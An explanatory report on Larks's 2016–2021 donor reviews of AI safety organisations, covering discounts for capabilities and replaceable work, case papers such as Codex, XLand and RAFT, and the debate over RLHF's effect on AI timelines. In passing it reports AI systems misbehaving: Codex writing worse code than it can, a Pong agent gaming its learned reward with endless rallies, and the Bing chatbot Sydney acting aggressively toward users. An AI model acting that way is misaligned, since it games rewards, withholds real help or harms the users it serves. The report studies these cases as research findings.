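# Discounting capabilities and generic machine learning work in reviews of AI safety research

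## What did Larks's reviews measure, and why did some papers count for less?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. This report concerns the part of the field that deals with catastrophe, especially the chance that a future AI system far more capable than today's escapes human control. During the 2010s a small group of charities and university institutes began working on this problem, but donors had little information for choosing between them. From 2016 to 2021 a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly review for those donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to find where money and effort do the most good.

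Larks read the papers each organisation had produced over the year, judged what they added, and compared the result with the organisation's budget. Larks discounted some papers, giving the organisation less credit for them than their quality alone would suggest, or none. These papers covered work that made AI systems more capable, and work that machine learning researchers with no interest in catastrophe would have done anyway. (Machine learning, or ML, is the family of methods by which computers learn from data, and most modern AI is based on it.)

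### Who the reviews were for

Larks wrote for people who had already chosen AI risk as their cause, and did not try to compare AI risk research with other kinds of research. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarised the 2019 edition for the Alignment Newsletter (2019) and described its point of view as that of someone deciding which of several alignment organisations to donate to. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

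Larks modeled the reviews on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of securities analysts, who study companies for investors. In 2016 nobody seemed to be doing the equivalent for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group working on the mathematical theory of AI agents, but had not compared donating to MIRI with donating to other organizations.

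Open Philanthropy had asked to look at papers by MIRI's recent hires, since new money would pay for more people like them. Larks, an investor, thought this was plausibly a mistake and preferred to look at the whole output. A company can buy growth to hide a weakening core business, and a charity can likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders slow down.

The reviews became very long. The forum estimates reading times of 68 and 73 minutes for the last two, which Larks posted on 21 December 2020 and 23 December 2021. In August 2022 Larks announced the end of the series (Larks 2022, *Larks's Quick takes*), citing lack of time, a growing number of conflicts of interest, and the arrival of large funders such as Open Philanthropy and FTX, then a cryptocurrency exchange with a philanthropic arm. A small donor who gave to a large organisation that those funders already supported would now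 mostly free up the funders' money, and one who gave to a large organisation they had turned down was quite likely to be wrong. That left small organisations the funders had never heard of, and Larks probably could not help with those either.

### A year of papers against a budget

Larks first compared each organisation's output with its spending. In 2016 MIRI spent around $1,750,000, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford roughly $1,400,000, and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute about $170,000, so the last needed a much smaller amount of good work to look like good value. This ratio measures average cost-effectiveness, meaning what past money bought. Donors care about what the next dollar will buy, which Larks considered as a second step. From 2018 the reviews estimated how long each organisation could run on the money it had, as a rough gauge of how urgently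 it needed more. In 2019, for example, CHAI had about $4,650,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $2,150,000 the following year, so its money would last about 2.2 years at that rate.

Research output is harder to measure than spending because it has no agreed unit. Larks conceded at the start that nobody can observe how much a paper changes the risk, so AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell's years of life or an investor's profits. Larks read the papers and used judgement, with a few conventions to keep it consistent. The year ran from December to November, because each review came out before December's papers were in. When an author belonged to both a university and an organisation working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), Larks credited the organisation. Larks did not give anyone credit twice for the same work, and did not count half-finished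 results on a research forum until someone wrote them up.

Larks concentrated on papers and largely set aside conferences, lobbying and publicity, partly because papers are easier to measure. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them better than popular or political campaigns do. The 2018 review describes a simple model of this called the "research flywheel", in which identifying interesting problems draws newcomers into the field, and then solving some of those problems gives it prestige and draws in more people.

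Larks pointed out most of the method's weaknesses. The method favoured older organisations, which had a record to inspect. Larks generally had not checked the proofs in the papers, and admitted finding wordy strategy papers easier to judge than technical ones, despite thinking the technical ones much more valuable. With a large academic group like CHAI, Larks sampled the papers that seemed most relevant and left out the rest, so a paper could get no credit because the review never mentioned it. For a group that published a lot, these omissions may have mattered as much as any stated discount.

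### Why a donor would separate safety from capabilities

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, whatever its stated purpose. Generic ML work is research that people with no interest in catastrophic risk would have done anyway. The two overlap a good deal, since most ordinary ML research is meant to improve performance, but some work fits only one category. If a safety group invented a training method that made every model stronger and that nobody else was close to finding, that would be capabilities research but not generic work. A paper on preventing collisions between delivery robots could be generic without adding much to what AI can do.

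A donor has reason to care because safety work is in a race with capabilities work, as Larks described in 2019. Many problems need solving before anyone can build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and one of them is to avoid building an unsafe AGI in the meantime. Larks wrote that if all AI research were safety-conscious, there would be little risk and little hurry. Since it is not, the progress of safety work relative to capabilities work matters more than the absolute amount of either. If a project brings the solution of some safety problem forward by a month but brings AGI forward by two, the donor has paid for a project that leaves less time for safety work. Differential progress is the usual name for the opposite result, in which safety advances faster than capabilities.

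This reasoning assumes that AGI is possible, that it is dangerous by default, and that research published now affects when it arrives. Larks's readers mostly shared these premises, but someone who rejects any of them has much less reason to mark down competent engineering work.

### How the criteria changed

The 2016 review had one test of this kind, replaceability. For each paper, Larks asked whether it would "likely have been created anyway by non-safety-concerned AI researchers". MIRI's theoretical work did very well because hardly anyone outside AI safety would write it and, Larks added, few safety researchers outside MIRI would either. That addition makes the test stricter, because another safety charity might have produced a paper that industry would not.

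Usefulness and replaceability could also favor different organizations. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly, but thought MIRI's was significantly harder to replace. When MIRI announced plans to do more machine learning work, Larks worried that mainstream researchers were much better placed to do it. But Larks conceded that they had generally not done it, and a donor's decision should depend on whether others would actually do the work.

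The 2016 test does not imply that a paper might do harm. Larks did mention differential progress in that review, but in a list of neglected questions, asking whether it is advantageous to promote one type of AI development over others.

Larks first raised the concern that some safety work could do harm in the 2017 review. Larks was pleased to count some 95 papers responding to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues that focused on problems ordinary ML researchers could work on. But Larks did not want to give too much credit to work that improved only "local" safety, which means making a present-day system behave better without addressing the large problems, "because this work probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". Larks did not explain how, but the likely reason is that such work makes AI more useful. People will buy a household robot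 that no longer breaks things, so money and talent flow into the underlying technology without any progress on how to control a far more capable system. Larks wrote that there were many papers in this category but "for obvious reasons" did not name them.

Larks had been suspicious of local safety work the previous year, but the 2018 review treated the question more evenly, under the heading "Near vs Far Safety Research". One approach is to make contemporary ML systems safer, on the theory that AGI will grow out of them and that ideas can be tested only on real systems. The other is to reason directly about superintelligent AI, especially about problems that ordinary ML research will neither solve nor make irrelevant along the way. Readers who favoured the near approach would lean towards CHAI, and those who favoured the far approach towards MIRI. Larks wrote, "I am not sure how to relatively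 value these two things."

Larks was firmer about topics that are often called AI safety, and thought work on them was not important to support unless it bore directly on AGI. Self-driving cars, for instance, would in Larks's view cause only localised tragedies, which their makers had strong incentives to prevent.

The three rules under "Differential AI progress" in Larks's 2021 review first appeared in 2019, in the same words. Larks kept the section in 2020.

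- Safety research is less valuable to the extent that it "also enhances capabilities".
- Capabilities research is more valuable to the extent that it "re-orientates subsequent research by third parties into more safety-tractable areas".
- Safety results that would come naturally as "a by-product of capabilities research" are less attractive to finance; autonomous vehicles were the example.

All three are matters of degree. A project with a small capabilities externality (a gain in general AI capability as a side effect of safety work) would lose only a little credit, and Larks never set a cutoff past which a paper stopped being safety research.

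Under the rule about third parties, capabilities research can earn credit. If a new technique makes AI stronger but also draws other developers towards systems that are easier to understand or correct, the field may end up safer. Larks had approved of a similar argument in 2018. Daniel Eth had proposed research on nanoscale neural probes as a way to favour whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, over other routes to human-level AI. The probes might also speed up loosely brain-inspired AI, which Larks considered undesirable. But Eth argued that they were more likely to put emulation ahead of brain-inspired AI than to put brain-inspired AI ahead of AI designed from scratch, and Larks called this an especially good point. The rule's phrase "more valuable" is only a comparison, though, and Larks did not say whether steering other developers well could ever outweigh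 the harm of making AI stronger.

Larks kept the near and far approaches in the new section but changed the emphasis. Work on contemporary systems still offered faster feedback, but Larks now added that it was more replaceable. Work on superintelligence was less likely to come from researchers unconcerned with safety, but it required "much more faith in theoretical arguments". Elsewhere in the 2019 review, Larks explained why some safety problems get fixed without dedicated safety work. Companies building self-driving cars or helpers for the video game Minecraft encounter these problems early, in a fairly harmless form, and have their own reasons to fix them.

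A smaller change supports the same conclusion. Larks labelled papers by topic so that readers could search for them, and the list of labels included capabilities in 2021 but not in 2019.

### Harmful, replaceable or poor

By 2019, then, a paper might earn little credit for one of three reasons, and they call for different responses.

On this view, a paper is harmful if the world would be better off without it because it brings dangerous AI closer. A well-executed paper of this kind does more damage than a poor one, because more laboratories use it to speed up their work.

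Replaceability concerns what the donor's money changed, not how good the paper is. An organisation's staff may deserve admiration for a superb paper, but if another laboratory would have published it the same spring, the donor's money brought it forward by a few weeks at most. Larks took the same attitude to some writing on strategy, suspecting that people already interested in the field would produce a certain amount of it without funding.

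Poor work teaches the reader little, whoever wrote it and even if nobody else would have written it. From 2018, Larks gave such work its own section, complaining that the field's growth had brought in many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" and that peer review was extremely bad at stopping them. These papers may also use up scarce funding, and enough of them could put off good researchers.

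Readers could not always tell why Larks had left a paper out of the reviews. Larks did not name the "local" safety papers of 2017. From 2018 on, Larks described a "non-aggression convention" under which people in the field ignore weak work rather than attack it, and largely followed it. Larks might have thought an unmentioned paper was dangerous or weak, or might not have had time to read it.

The harm discount is also in tension with judging organisations by their published papers. Larks thought that safety research with implications for capabilities was best left unpublished. But a reviewer cannot score unpublished work, so an organisation that responsibly withholds its research looks unproductive. Larks recognised that funding secret work on trust invites charlatans, while refusing to fund it rewards people for disclosing what they should keep private. MIRI made the problem concrete in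 November 2018, when it announced that most of its results would stay internal by default.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of discount can matter. Larks published no formula for discounting papers, and wrote in 2018 of having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

Suppose organisations A and B each spend $1m in a year, and all their papers are equally good. Of A's ten papers, four would have appeared anyway, two mainly raise capabilities, and four have neither fault. B publishes six papers, all without either fault.

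| How the papers count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper counts as one | 10 | 6 |
| Discounted papers count as zero | 4 | 6 |
| Replaceable papers count as zero, capabilities papers as minus one | 2 | 6 |

If every paper counts equally, A costs $100,000 per paper and B about $167,000. If discounted papers count as zero, A's cost rises to $250,000 per counted paper, which is more than B's. If capabilities papers are instead subtracted as harmful, A costs $500,000 per net paper.

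Less severe discounts give results in between. If a replaceable paper earns credit *r* and a capabilities paper earns credit *c*, A's score is 4 + 4*r* + 2*c*, and A beats B only if 2*r* + *c* is greater than 1. When capabilities papers count as zero, A wins if the reviewer gives replaceable papers more than half credit. That could be fair if the other laboratory's version would have come out a few years later. When each capabilities paper subtracts a full point, A can at best tie, and only if every replaceable paper gets full credit.

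The example also assumes that the two faults fall on different papers. Suppose instead that A's two capabilities papers are among the four that would have appeared anyway. Then A's money did not cause the harm, because someone else would have published the same results. Those four papers count as zero, the other six count in full, and A and B tie at six each. Replaceability removes blame as well as credit, so a reviewer who subtracts points for a capabilities paper also has to ask whether it would have appeared without the organisation.

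## Which papers and organisations were marked down, and did it change where the money went?

Larks labelled very few papers as capabilities research. The label first appeared in the 2020 review, on two papers, and in 2021 Larks gave it to three out of more than a hundred. The label described a paper's topic, so it did not always mean that Larks gave the paper less credit.

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, one of the two papers from 2020, is an example. In it, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo proposed splitting the risk from an AI agent into how capable it is, how general its abilities are, and how much control people have over it. The paper is about measuring danger, and Larks did not suggest that it made AI more capable.

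The other paper came from OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models. Tom Henighan and colleagues measured how models improve with more computing power. The gains were smooth across several domains and showed no sign of nearing a limit, and extra computing power helped more when used for a bigger model than for training a small one longer. Larks summarised this without criticism. A year later Larks gave the label "forecasting" to a similar study by Lukas Finnveden of FHI, which examined how the GPT models' performance scales on a variety of tasks. People can use findings like these both to predict AGI and to build it, so either label would have suited either paper.

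Larks also left the label off some obvious candidates. Larks gave the 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, a separate label. A project that used human judgements to train a model to write better summaries was classed as "value learning", and Larks praised the care taken over the quality of the feedback. A list of the labelled papers would therefore miss much of the capabilities work that Larks read.

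### The three papers of 2021

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described Codex, a large GPT model they had trained further on public code. They asked it to write short Python functions from descriptions in plain English, then ran automatic tests to check whether each function worked. Codex was an early relative of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. When a programmer's existing code was bad, Codex tended to write more bad code, even though it could write better.

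Larks thought this could be a good safety lesson, since it is a small example of a system that has an ability but does not use it to help its user. But Larks concluded that "overall this does seem rather like capacity-enhancing research to me". This was the only one of the three papers that Larks explicitly criticised. The authors included Jan Leike, who had joined OpenAI to work on safety, and they discussed safety among the consequences of releasing such a tool. They still presented the paper as a study of how well a model can program.

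*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Adam Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, addressed a limitation of the company's game-playing systems. AlphaZero could learn chess, shogi or Go with one algorithm, but learning one game did not help it with the next. The team built XLand, a three-dimensional world that can be rearranged into a huge variety of games, and trained several generations of agents in it on tasks selected at each stage to be hard but not impossible. Larks thought XLand was much more general than the board games and called the paper "worryingly-titled", presumably because it presented the result as progress towards general ability.

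The third paper came from Ought, a San Francisco charity that studies ways to split hard tasks into pieces that people can check. With researchers from elsewhere, it published RAFT, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for language models that see only a few labelled examples. The tasks came from users of Elicit, Ought's automated research assistant. One was to sort the ethics statements that authors attach to papers at a large machine learning conference. Larks wrote that the benchmark aimed to measure how far models were from automating economically valuable work, and added the label without further comment. A benchmark gives developers a target and a way to check whether they have reached it, though it does not itself make any model stronger.

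All three teams had presented their papers as work on what models can do, so Larks was not correcting a false claim about safety. The label still mattered because Larks was reviewing the organisations for their contribution to safety. It mattered most for Ought, because RAFT was its only paper that Larks reviewed that year.

### Ought's defence of Elicit

Larks had sent Ought a draft of its section, and the capabilities label stayed in the published version. One of Ought's co-founders later defended the organisation in the comments, in reply to a reader's question. The reader recalled that Ought had won early endorsements for testing the ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and had since moved on to Elicit, "which seems really cool but doesn't feel very alignment related to me". Neither the question nor the reply mentioned RAFT or the label.

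The first of the co-founder's two arguments was about how to train powerful AI. Developers can train a system end to end, rewarding it only for the final result, or they can build it from steps that a person can understand. For a question about the scientific literature, the steps might be to list smaller questions, find papers on each, answer each from a paper's abstract, and combine the answers. Ought thought that building systems from such steps might be safer, and used Elicit to test whether this could work as well as end-to-end training.

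The other argument was about differential progress. AI is naturally good at goals with quick feedback, such as getting clicks, and worse at helping people find out what is true or make good plans. The co-founder argued that if AI is going to improve quickly anyway, somebody should make sure it also helps with research and policy, including AI policy.

A commenter from outside Ought offered a third reason, that building a real product would show which alignment problems researchers were exaggerating and which they had overlooked. The commenter said engineers often find that a frightening theoretical problem never comes up in practice, and that something easy on paper is intractable.

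The first argument is the strongest, because few companies have a commercial reason to prefer checkable steps if end-to-end training works just as well. But Ought said that it wanted to match or exceed what end-to-end training could do, since few people would use a safer method that produced much weaker systems. To succeed, it had to make a competitive product, and in doing so it might discover ways to make everyone's models more useful. The argument also fits Elicit much better than RAFT, because RAFT measures how well a model classifies text, and a model trained end to end can score just as well as one built from checkable steps.

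### Cotra's proposal

The co-founder's reply quoted *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to make large, general models better at achieving specific human goals, which sounds like ordinary product development. Larks had reviewed the essay and called it excellent, while noting that a one-sentence description "makes this sound pretty bad".

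A distinction between what a model can do and what it tries to do persuaded Larks. A model such as GPT-3 seems to have the knowledge to solve many problems, but its training taught it only to continue text. Cotra proposed getting models to use that knowledge without making them bigger or otherwise more powerful. In one version, which she called sandwiching, researchers choose a task that experts do better than lay people. They try to get the model to help lay people reach the experts' level, using only methods that would not need the experts. The experts then check the answers. This is practice for the problem people will face when nobody is expert enough to check an AI's work.

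Larks labelled Cotra's essay "strategy". Unlike RAFT, it has a plan for learning how to supervise a system that knows more than its users. It is harder to defend on replaceability, because companies also want their models to do what customers ask. The essay has a section on this objection, and Larks's source list links directly to it, but Larks did not say in the summary whether Cotra's answer was convincing.

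Larks had also given credit to a 2019 research programme, set out by Arthur Szlam and colleagues, for an assistant that would help people playing Minecraft. Larks did not think alignment had motivated it, but the assistant would have to work out what a player wanted from a typed message, and Larks hoped that this would draw mainstream researchers into alignment problems. The credit follows the rule about third parties, but it is in some tension with the same review's use of Minecraft helpers as an example of products whose makers would deal with safety problems themselves. If mainstream researchers did more alignment work, a donor would need to pay for less of it.

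### Judging whole organisations

Larks's doubts about individual papers rarely extended to the organisations that published them. In the 2021 review, Larks called OpenAI and DeepMind potentially excellent places to work and observed that a growing share of the best research was coming from inside companies. Larks mentioned GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as background to the companies' safety research, without counting them against it. Larks seems to have scored a company's capabilities work as zero, even though the reasoning about differential progress allows for a negative score.

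MIRI benefited most from the test of replaceability. In every review from 2019 to 2021, Larks said that MIRI's mathematical work was notably hard to replace. That did not guarantee the work would succeed, and after MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, outsiders could not tell how it was doing. Larks gave the secret research little credit. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down, and most of its engineers left. Larks's opinion of MIRI hardly changed, because it had never depended on that work.

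Larks's assessment of CHAI was more mixed. Larks thought it did better than many organisations at engaging with academia, including researchers at the cutting edge of work unrelated to safety, but not all of its research concerned existential risk, which was a drawback for donors. Because Larks reviewed only a sample of CHAI's papers, the generic work did not lower the group's standing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge fared worse. Larks wrote in 2019 that its research was not focused enough to justify donations for AI risk, though by 2020 its focus seemed to have improved a good deal. The problem with CSER's work was its relevance, not any risk of speeding up AI. Its papers that year included one on new sources of animal feed.

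Grant-makers are even harder to judge this way, because the work they fund is spread across many laboratories. The Future of Life Institute in Boston had distributed money from Elon Musk, and Larks read more than 26 papers from its 2015 grants alone.

Larks used a quicker method to assess the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, which funds doctoral students interested in the long-term effects of AI. The fellowship had chosen seven students in 2018 and eight in 2019. In the 2021 review, Larks scanned the abstracts listed on their websites and found that over half of the 15 had no publications relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021. Only two had written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant.

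This was the closest Larks came to measuring generic ML work, and the result looks bad for a programme that donors might take for safety funding. But Open Philanthropy had not intended the fellowships only for safety research, and said they were partly meant to build a community. Larks did not find the community argument convincing, since there was little sign that the fellows worked together. Scanning abstracts is a rough method, and a student who publishes ordinary machine learning papers may turn to safety after graduating. Still, the money had so far mostly funded research that a safety donor would not have chosen.

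### Why Larks named so few papers

Larks did not name the "local" safety papers of 2017 and never stated why. Larks may have wanted to avoid giving offence or advertising work that could speed up AI. In the later reviews, Larks wrote much more about a related silence, the "non-aggression convention" on poor research, and made a good case against it before deciding to follow it.

Most scientific fields ignore bad papers, which is easy and annoys nobody. But every reader then has to discover independently that a paper is worthless. Larks had evidence that bad papers are not obvious to everyone, though experts may assume they are. Several times Larks had met people worth respecting who admired work that Larks found pointless. Such people had also argued persuasively that work Larks admired was very bad, and Larks had learned of their opinion only by chance. Newcomers outside the right social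 circles never hear these conversations and may waste a lot of time.

Larks added in 2018 that effective altruists had twice openly criticised groups for careless reasoning, and that both criticisms seemed right in hindsight. But both groups belonged to the movement, while weak papers on AI came mostly from academics with looser ties to it. Larks did not want to break the convention alone, and from 2019 also admitted to being "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse".

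The same argument applies to capabilities work, perhaps with more force, because a donor who cannot recognise a harmful paper may fund more harmful work rather than just waste some money. Larks said only a little more about papers labelled as capabilities work than about other weak papers. Larks explained the criticism of one, which came from a large company that did not need small donors, but left readers to work out what the label implied about RAFT.

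### Where Larks gave

Each review ended with Larks's own donations, written in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Larks encoded them so that readers would reach their own conclusions first.

| Review | Where Larks gave or planned to give |
|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with less to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2017 | MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, with less to AI Impacts |
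| 2018 | CHAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2019 | CHAI, Ought, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund |

AI Impacts studies when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps university groups with things their universities make difficult, such as hiring engineers. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and gives many of its grants to individual researchers and small projects.

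Replaceability did affect where some of this money went. Larks wrote in 2019 of having supported MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and "highly non-replaceable". But Larks could no longer in good faith give to an organisation that disclosed so little, and noted that its budget was already large.

Larks saw a reason to discount CHAI but donated anyway. In 2019, Larks acknowledged that CHAI had plenty of cash and that a considerable part of its work dealt with near-term issues, but donated again because there were few other ways to pay for technical safety research. The next year, Larks worried that academic groups get "distracted", but still planned a significant donation.

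The capabilities discount did not clearly decide any donation. OpenAI and DeepMind published the most capabilities research, but Larks had ruled them out regardless of what they published, because a small donor could not meaningfully support a company with such rich backers.

Ought is the only test of whether the label changed where the money went, because it did take donations. In 2019 Larks called it a very valuable project and planned to give. Ought was not seeking money from the public in 2020. By the end of 2021 it was accepting donations again, RAFT was its only reviewed paper, and Larks gave it nothing. The label may have contributed, but Larks did not mention Ought in the decision, and Ought's reserves alone could explain it. They covered about 1.9 years of planned spending, and Larks was generally sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months in reserve. When Larks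 gave in 2019, Ought's reserves covered about 0.7 years.

Larks's stated reasons in 2021 were that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had the money for their plans, and that others did not reveal enough for anyone to evaluate them. Larks still donated to the Long-Term Future Fund based on information shared in private, despite criticising it at length because its website was months out of date and left out about $3.5m of grants. Larks had also asked the organisations under review which other group they would most like to see funded, and the fund won easily.

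Giving to the fund also left its managers to decide which projects were really about safety and which to discount. Larks checked their choices afterwards and estimated that 85% of the money in 2021 went to grants Larks would also have made.

Readers also seem to have focused on which organisations needed money and could use it. One counted only four of 17 organisations in the 2020 review as publicly asking for donations, and concluded that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was the best choice among them. An employee of CSER replied that academic groups always welcome money, and another commenter said that the Future of Life Institute was short of funds for policy research. A different reader wrote that the review had made them more inclined to give to the Long-Term Future Fund. None of these commenters mentioned capabilities research.

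## Can a reviewer tell safety work from capabilities work?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train an AI agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. Larks named it as a possible favourite of the year, in a review that also expressed doubts about "local" safety work. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was using a version of the method to train its chatbot ChatGPT. People worried about catastrophic risk then disagreed about whether the research had made the world safer, so the paper is a good test of whether a reviewer can apply a capabilities discount at all.

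### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works well for games that keep score, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for cleaning a table. An agent trained on a rough approximation may earn a high score without doing what people wanted.

Christiano and colleagues learned the reward function from people's judgments. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. People keep comparing new clips as the agent improves. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long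 rallies.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are *A* and *B*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)). Equal totals give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but a simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

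A careful reader in 2017 could have found both a safety motive and a capabilities motive in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The paper cited concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and also expressed the hope that the work could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers set out to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), summarisation took 60,000 human labels, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. They had asked labellers only to ensure accuracy, and the labellers preferred copied sentences.

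OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then to rank the model's own answers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. The whole process is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the team called the resulting models InstructGPT.

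Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training made it both less likely to mislead people and much more pleasant to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

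### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people cannot judge an AI's work correctly. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study where it fails and build better methods on it.

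Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI more profitable but thought the effect was small. He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to them commercially. He also argued that holding it back would have left people unaware of how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had, in total, shortened the time until powerful AI by a few days.

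The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10bn of extra investment in capabilities research, largely because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved at least half the blame. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

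Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200bn to $500bn, so an extra $10bn would add 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. If half of that effect came from RLHF, the critic's figure for RLHF is 4 to 8 weeks.

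There is better evidence on whether imitation alone would have produced a similar product. Christiano pointed out that two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, differed only modestly in performance, even though just the later one had full RLHF. But OpenAI had trained the earlier model on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it also benefited from human feedback, and the two may have differed in other ways. More direct evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. This favours the critic, but it does not show how much better the answers were, or whether the public would have ignored a chatbot without RLHF.

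The critic also mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. The claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF on Sydney was an outsider's guess. If it was right, Sydney might show what happens to a product without RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

### Would someone else have done it?

In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier papers, going back to 2011, on training agents with human ratings or rankings. They acknowledged that their basic approach was not new and described their contribution as making it practical with modern deep learning. Others could therefore easily have supplied the idea, though perhaps not the engineering. The critic observed that apart from Anthropic, founded largely by former OpenAI staff, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its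 own RLHF training before ChatGPT.

Christiano thought the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if colleagues had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI. Schulman's team is therefore poor evidence of what people with no interest in safety would have done.

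Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. He is right, but his point about timing also applies to the harm. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers had two more years to build on it, but companies also had that extra time to profit from it.

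Christiano conceded that safety researchers had gotten less out of that time than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods, such as AI systems debating in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on models that turned out to be about a hundred times too small. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models. This seems a stronger argument against the research than the investment figures. Even the critic's estimate is only a matter of weeks, which a real advance in safety could easily justify, but the advances RLHF was supposed to lead to were slow to arrive.

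### A stricter test

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety researchers show that their work improves safety relative to general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and planning on typical tasks. Researchers would measure how much a method improves some aspect of safety, then check whether it also improves scores that tend to correlate with general capabilities. The most cautious researchers would avoid advancing general capabilities at all.

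One example is anomaly detection, which is identifying inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher can therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a stronger model, but that makes the model no safer than it would have been by default. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, estimated that even perfect classification accuracy would raise detection to only about 88% on a scale where 100% is perfect, so further improvement requires work on detection itself.

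Hendrycks and Mazeika referred to a "safety-capabilities ratio" without giving a formula. One way to express the idea is to take a method's safety gain and subtract the gain that usually accompanies its increase in capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has then made no differential progress, while one that adds two points of detection and no accuracy has made two points of differential progress.

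The test would have helped little with the 2017 paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest Atari scores as one measure of general capability, and on most of the games the agents trained on human feedback did no better than ordinary ones. A reviewer would have found little capability gain in those scores, and no separate measure of safety to compare it with. Atari scores cannot measure the commercially important advance, which was the ability to train agents on tasks that have no score.

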